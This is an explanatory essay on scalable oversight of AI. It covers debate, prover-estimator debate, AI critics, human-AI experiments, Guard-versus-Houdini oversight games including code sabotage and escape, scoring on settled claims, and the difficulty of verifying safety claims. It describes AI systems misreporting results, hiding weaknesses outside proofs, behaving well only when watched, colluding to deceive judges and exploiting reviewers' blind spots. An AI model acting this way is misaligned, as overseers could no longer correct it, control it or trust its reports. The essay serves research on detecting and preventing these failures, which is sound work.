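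*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example of such a mistake from a month earlier. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra tested other models but limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Re-running the code would have given 22% again, but a person who asked why the answers were missing would have found the faulty setting.

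Choosing a question may also be harder for AI than answering one. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

### Trusting a certificate instead of its author

If a sound check accepts a certificate, it doesn't matter how capable or dishonest its author is. The supervisor still has to judge whether the certified statement accurately expresses the claim and covers everything important.

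A certificate guarantees only the properties it covers. For example, a proof that an encryption program always gives the right output doesn't cover how long the program takes, and attackers can sometimes work out a secret key from the timing. An AI system could deliberately hide a weakness in a property the proof doesn't cover. Certificates are also unavailable for most empirical claims.

*Prover-verifier games* are meant to provide something similar for ordinary reasoning. A strong model, the prover, learns to write solutions that a weaker model or a person can check. In one version, the verifier also trains on wrong but convincing solutions from a "sneaky" prover. The result is only as reliable as the verifier, and Recchia and colleagues suggest that even a helpful prover may produce specious arguments on harder problems.

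### Following a debate between AI systems

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018. Two AI systems defend opposing answers and attack each other's arguments, a person decides which one won, and training rewards the winner. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose, which would make honesty the best strategy.

The human judge has to decide only the point that the debaters end up disputing. In the gene report, one debater might cite an experiment as evidence that gene G helps cause disease X, and the other might reply that the experiment used cells from healthy people. The judge can check that by reading the paper. But if nobody has done an experiment that distinguishes cause from effect, debate can't settle whether G helps cause X.

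Irving and colleagues supported the idea with a result from complexity theory. A judge with limited time can settle the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check, by reading a single argument. The same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE by watching a debate between perfect players. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and computer scientists believe it is much larger than NP.

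A board game shows how debate achieves this. In this example, a system claims that the first player can always force a win within 100 moves. With ten legal moves each turn, there are up to 10<sup>100</sup> possible games, far too many to examine. In a debate, that system plays the first player's moves and its opponent plays the replies. The system can win whatever its opponent does if the claim is true, but the opponent can prevent a win within 100 moves if it is false. The judge therefore only has to look at how one game ended.

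The result assumes perfect play, which could take an enormous amount of computing. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites later work by Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues on "doubly-efficient" debate, which gives guarantees for some problems even when the honest debater has limited computing power.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

An honest debater can know that an argument is wrong and still be unable to say where the error is. Suppose *N* is the product of two different 309-digit primes, and a dishonest debater claims that *N* is prime. He divides the possible values of its smaller factor into 1,000 ranges and asserts that each range contains no factor of *N*. Exactly one of the 1,000 assertions is false, but the honest debater may be unable to tell which.

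His opponent can quickly show that *N* is not prime, because there are tests for this that don't reveal the factors. But nobody knows a practical way to find which range contains a factor. If the rules let her challenge only one assertion, she will pick the false one 0.1% of the time.

Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*. In this example the opponent could show the judge her test, but a long argument about a drug or an AI system seldom has such a shortcut. The judge also can't reject every argument in which nobody finds a flaw, because that would rule out all the sound ones.

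Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed *prover-estimator debate* in 2025 as a reply. The prover breaks a claim into parts, and the estimator gives each part a probability of being true. The prover must then say which estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. The estimator no longer has to locate the flaw. She can give each of the 1,000 assertions a probability of 99.9%, and if we treat them as independent, the chance that all of them are true is

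0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.37.

The argument therefore does not establish that *N* is prime. The prover gains almost nothing by disputing any one estimate, because each is off by so little. Under the protocol's assumptions, an honest debater needs only about as much computing power as a dishonest one.

One of these assumptions is that the argument is *stable*, meaning that tiny changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion. If *N* really were prime, all 1,000 assertions would be true, but the estimator could still lower the probability of each by 0.1%, which would reduce the probability of the conclusion to 37%. An honest prover would need a different argument, such as one with several independent lines of evidence, which would hold even if any one of them failed. Nobody has shown that every important true claim has a stable argument.

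### What the debate experiments have tested

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 by asking judges questions about stories they couldn't read. The AI debaters could read the stories and quote from them, and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help.

The judges in that experiment lacked information that the debaters could supply. A supervisor of a more able system may have all the information and still not follow the argument, so success with stories doesn't show that debate will work for that supervisor.

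The usual comparison also favours debate. Several experiments compare it with a single AI adviser that researchers randomly assign to argue for the right or the wrong answer, so trusting the adviser gives 50% accuracy. A real system normally argues for its own best answer, and trusting it may work very well. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, know of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method did better than judges who heard a leading model argue for its own choice.

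### Using AI critics

A critic is an AI system that looks for errors in another system's work and reports them to a person, who decides whether they are real. Confirming an error can be much easier than finding it. If a critic reports that step 40 of a calculation divides by zero, the supervisor can go straight to that step. But when an objection is as hard to check as the original claim, the critic hasn't made the supervisor's task any easier.

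A critic's review is harder to interpret when it reports no errors. In most rows of the table above, even the best model failed to name roughly a fifth of the errors. A critic built on the same model as the author may also miss the same kinds of errors, and if it rates its own output above better human work, it may approve a bad result because the result matches what it would have written.

People may also fail to use a model's help well. However, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who could chat with an unreliable model answered difficult questions better than the people or the model alone. This suggested that people could get good answers from a system they could not trust.

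Recchia and colleagues reexamined the transcripts and found a less encouraging explanation for the results of one of the two tests, which used exam questions. People who reached the right answer had sent the model fewer messages on average (4.5, compared with 5.6 for wrong answers), and accuracy was highest when they sent none. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

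That strategy can beat both the person and the model. If a person knows 40% of the answers and a model is independently right on 70%, together they get

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 82%.

But the person catches none of the model's errors on the other 60% of questions. Once the model contains all of the person's knowledge, the person's review no longer improves accuracy.

The transcripts don't prove that people used this strategy, because harder questions probably take more messages and produce more wrong answers. The strategy also can't explain the gains in the other test, about long stories that nobody had time to read in full, because the number of messages there had no clear relation to accuracy.

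In a new trial, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each about surgery, two areas of law and Lojban. The participants saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received research suggestions from GPT-4 for checking its answer. Participants with suggestions were right 73% of the time and those without were right 74% of the time, so both groups would have done slightly better by accepting every GPT-4 answer.

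The 20 minutes of research also made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Several participants said they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as a sign that it was right. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions for the questions GPT-4 got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer. A stronger model might write better suggestions, and a surgeon might use them better, so the trial is weak evidence about experts using current systems.

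### How oversight changes as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured what happens as the overseen system becomes more able than its overseer. They had AI models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from deceiving it or escaping. Each model received one rating as a Guard (*G*) and another as a Houdini (*H*), on the Elo scale used in chess. The Guard's chance of winning is

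1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*H* − *G*)/400</sup>).

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by a public website where people vote on which of two answers is better. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the Houdini is 400 points ahead in general ability:

| Game | The Guard's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
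| Mafia | Identify the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the other methods, but a judge who chose between the two sides at random would also be right about half the time. More encouragingly, more capable models became better judges without becoming better at misleading judges. This depends on the two debaters really opposing each other, and Engels and colleagues warn that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

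In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis won more often, mainly because their sabotage was more likely to work. When it did work, they were no better at hiding it. The programs were short, and people could often spot the sabotage easily, so real software could be harder to protect.

The percentages in the table already allow for *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so adding steps doesn't always help. If Guards and Houdinis of equal ability are evenly matched, and each point of general ability adds a point in the game, a single 400-point step succeeds 9% of the time. Two 200-point steps each succeed 24% of the time, and both succeed 6% of the time. If the game instead gives the Guard a 400-point advantage, the single step succeeds 50% of the time and both smaller steps succeed 58% of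 the time. Supervisors therefore need a check that favours the checker before they build a chain of checks.

### Scoring a system on claims that are settled later

A supervisor can judge a system by its record without following its reasoning. The system gives each claim a probability, and the supervisor waits for an experiment or a proof to settle it. A common measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false). Lower scores are better.

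Scoring a system by the squared error of its probabilities, where lower is better, rewards honest probabilities. If a system thinks a claim has a 70% chance of being true and reports 0.7, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it exaggerates and reports 0.9, its expected score rises to 0.25.

The supervisor still has to judge whether the settled claims resemble the ones that matter. A system could be honest about every claim that someone will test within a year and dishonest about claims that will take fifty years to test, and its score would not show it. The supervisor can make this harder by choosing which claims to test only after the system has answered. That doesn't help with claims that nobody could test soon, because the system can also recognise those claims.

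Supervisors can sometimes check a system's work without waiting, by using existing answers that the system hasn't seen. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to find a new training technique as good as one in a recent paper that was not in the agents' training data. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite thousands of dollars of computing. Owen and Bye warn in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise", which is a good reason to score the technique itself rather than rely on the AI's report of how well it works.

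### Training on outcomes

People can also use outcomes to train a system or direct its search. The system tries many approaches and keeps those that score best, so nobody has to understand why they work. The person's task is to choose an outcome that measures the right thing.

Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes AI agents that looked for ways to train a model without giving it the correct labels. After 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000, the agents achieved 97% of the improvement that correct labels would have brought. Anthropic's researchers had the correct labels, so they could measure this exactly.

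In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used the same approach on ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in AI models, including deception and flattery. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tested them on small models, and kept improving them for up to 48 hours. For comparison, 28 safety researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the behaviours, and the best AI method beat the best human one on each. On deception, it closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for people, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

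The comparison was uneven because the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The AI result was also the best of about 150 attempts, and picking the highest score favours lucky attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of about three points, the top score would be about eight points too high on average.

Chen and colleagues guarded against this with a benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods still worked on it, and mostly also worked in longer simulated conversations that were not used to choose them. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. A single outcome is therefore a poor target, and even several outcomes may share a gap that the system learns to exploit.

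### When errors are not random

The escalation rule uses an average rate at which reviewers miss errors, and that average assumes that nobody chooses the errors. Imagine a reviewer who misses 10% of wrong numbers and 90% of missing facts. If three quarters of ordinary errors are wrong numbers, he misses

0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 30%.

If a system leaves out a fact every time to get a false claim accepted, the reviewer will miss 90% of the errors, and his earlier record, though accurate, will no longer apply.

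The same thing can happen without any plan to deceive. If training rewards a system whenever a reviewer approves its work, the system will make fewer of the errors he catches, but nothing discourages the ones he misses. He then catches a smaller share of the errors, even as the work appears to improve.

Combining several checkers is also less useful against such a system, because it can look for a flaw that all of them miss. Random audits still help, since the system can't predict which claims people will examine, but auditors can miss flaws too. A sound check never accepts a false claim as long as its assumptions hold, so the system can exploit only the trusted base and the wording of the claim.

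### Claims about an AI system's own safety

The claim that a system will not act against its supervisors when it could get away with it is especially hard to verify. A system that has behaved well so far may be trustworthy, or it may misbehave only when it expects to get away with it. In either case, it will behave well in any test where it knows that it can't get away with misbehaviour. By Bayes' rule, even a thousand such tests don't change the odds between the two explanations.

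Giving the system a real opportunity to cause harm would test whether it is trustworthy, but if it failed, it would cause the harm that the test was meant to prevent. Supervisors can stage fake opportunities instead. If an untrustworthy system had a 10% chance of mistaking each one for real and acting on it, it would have only about a 0.5% chance (0.9<sup>50</sup>) of passing 50 independent tests. But if it held back whenever it had any doubt that an opportunity was real, it would pass all 50.

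There are also few established results to chain. A pharmacologist can draw on decades of trials of similar drugs, but no accepted theory predicts how a neural network will behave in a situation unlike its training. Findings about one model may not apply to the next, which may be more able and have learned differently. Chen and colleagues found that their methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is useful evidence, but it covers only behaviours that someone already knows how to measure. They cite Bowkis and colleagues (2026), who argue that automated research is most dangerous where no one knows how to do this, because flawed human judgement can let an AI researcher's errors pass undetected.

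Showing that a system is unsafe is much easier than showing that it is safe. A single transcript in which it lies to its supervisor refutes the claim that it never does, and anyone can read the transcript. Searching for such cases is a good use for AI systems, even ones that nobody fully trusts, because they can search on a scale that people can't match. A failed search is weaker evidence, particularly if the searching system might be biased against finding anything.

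Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes between evaluating an AI system's research output and evaluating the process that produced it. He suggests that AI systems could do a huge amount of experimental work to test and improve both kinds of evaluation. That would help most with systems that make honest mistakes. If the systems doing the research might be hiding their aims, their experiments on detecting this also need independent checks.

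The supervisor may also be biased from the start. Recchia and colleagues point out that someone who knows a system is usually right may be inclined to accept its assurances of safety, especially if their employer wants the system to be safe.

### Does the history of science offer a way out?

Some people who study scalable oversight take comfort from the history of science, because scientists have repeatedly reached truths that nobody could check at first. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, and most geologists rejected this until measurements of the sea floor persuaded them in the 1960s. They settled the question without a wiser supervisor by comparing predictions with observations and criticising one another's arguments, and AI systems could do the same.

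This is a good reason to think that supervisors don't need to already know the truth. But scientists had to wait about fifty years for the evidence on continental drift and about 2,100 years to detect stellar parallax. An AI company has to decide within months whether to release a system, and it may have trained the next one before the evidence about the first arrives.

Outcome tests also cover only part of science, and errors in the rest can persist for a long time. In 2015 a large group of psychologists reported their attempt to repeat 100 published studies. While 97% of the original studies had found a statistically significant effect, only 36% of the repeats did. Peer reviewers had approved the original papers, and most of the authors were presumably trying to be honest. Reviewing would be even harder if the authors were more able than the reviewers and might be trying to mislead them.

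Supervisors can still use the outcomes they eventually learn to test their other methods. They could run debates about questions whose answers only they know, and measure how often the judge is right. They could test critics the same way, including some cases where they instruct one AI system to deceive. If a method does well on these questions, it is reasonable to rely on it for similar ones. Its record is weaker evidence that a new system is safe, because no one has yet settled enough safety claims to show whether the method works for them too.
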